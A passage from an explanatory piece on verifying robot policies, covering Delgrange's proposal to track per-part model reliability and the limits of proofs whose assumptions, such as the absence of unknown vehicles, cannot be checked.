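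Delgrange proposes attaching a measure of reliability to each part of the model and continually updating it. The verifier could then mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had more data. It could also accept a new policy only if the policy was an improvement in every model compatible with the data so far. Some of those models would have traffic in the shortcut, so the verifier would reject the route. This check fails if none of the models includes forklifts. Delgrange also notes that current estimates of model error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

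A proof can still be useful for a narrow claim with a well-understood model, such as the stopping distance of an arm with a known maximum load. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers can monitor them. If the proof assumes a load of at most 5 kg, a force sensor can check the load before each lift. An assumption that no unknown vehicle will enter the aisle is much harder to check, because the robot would have to recognise a vehicle that its model doesn't contain.
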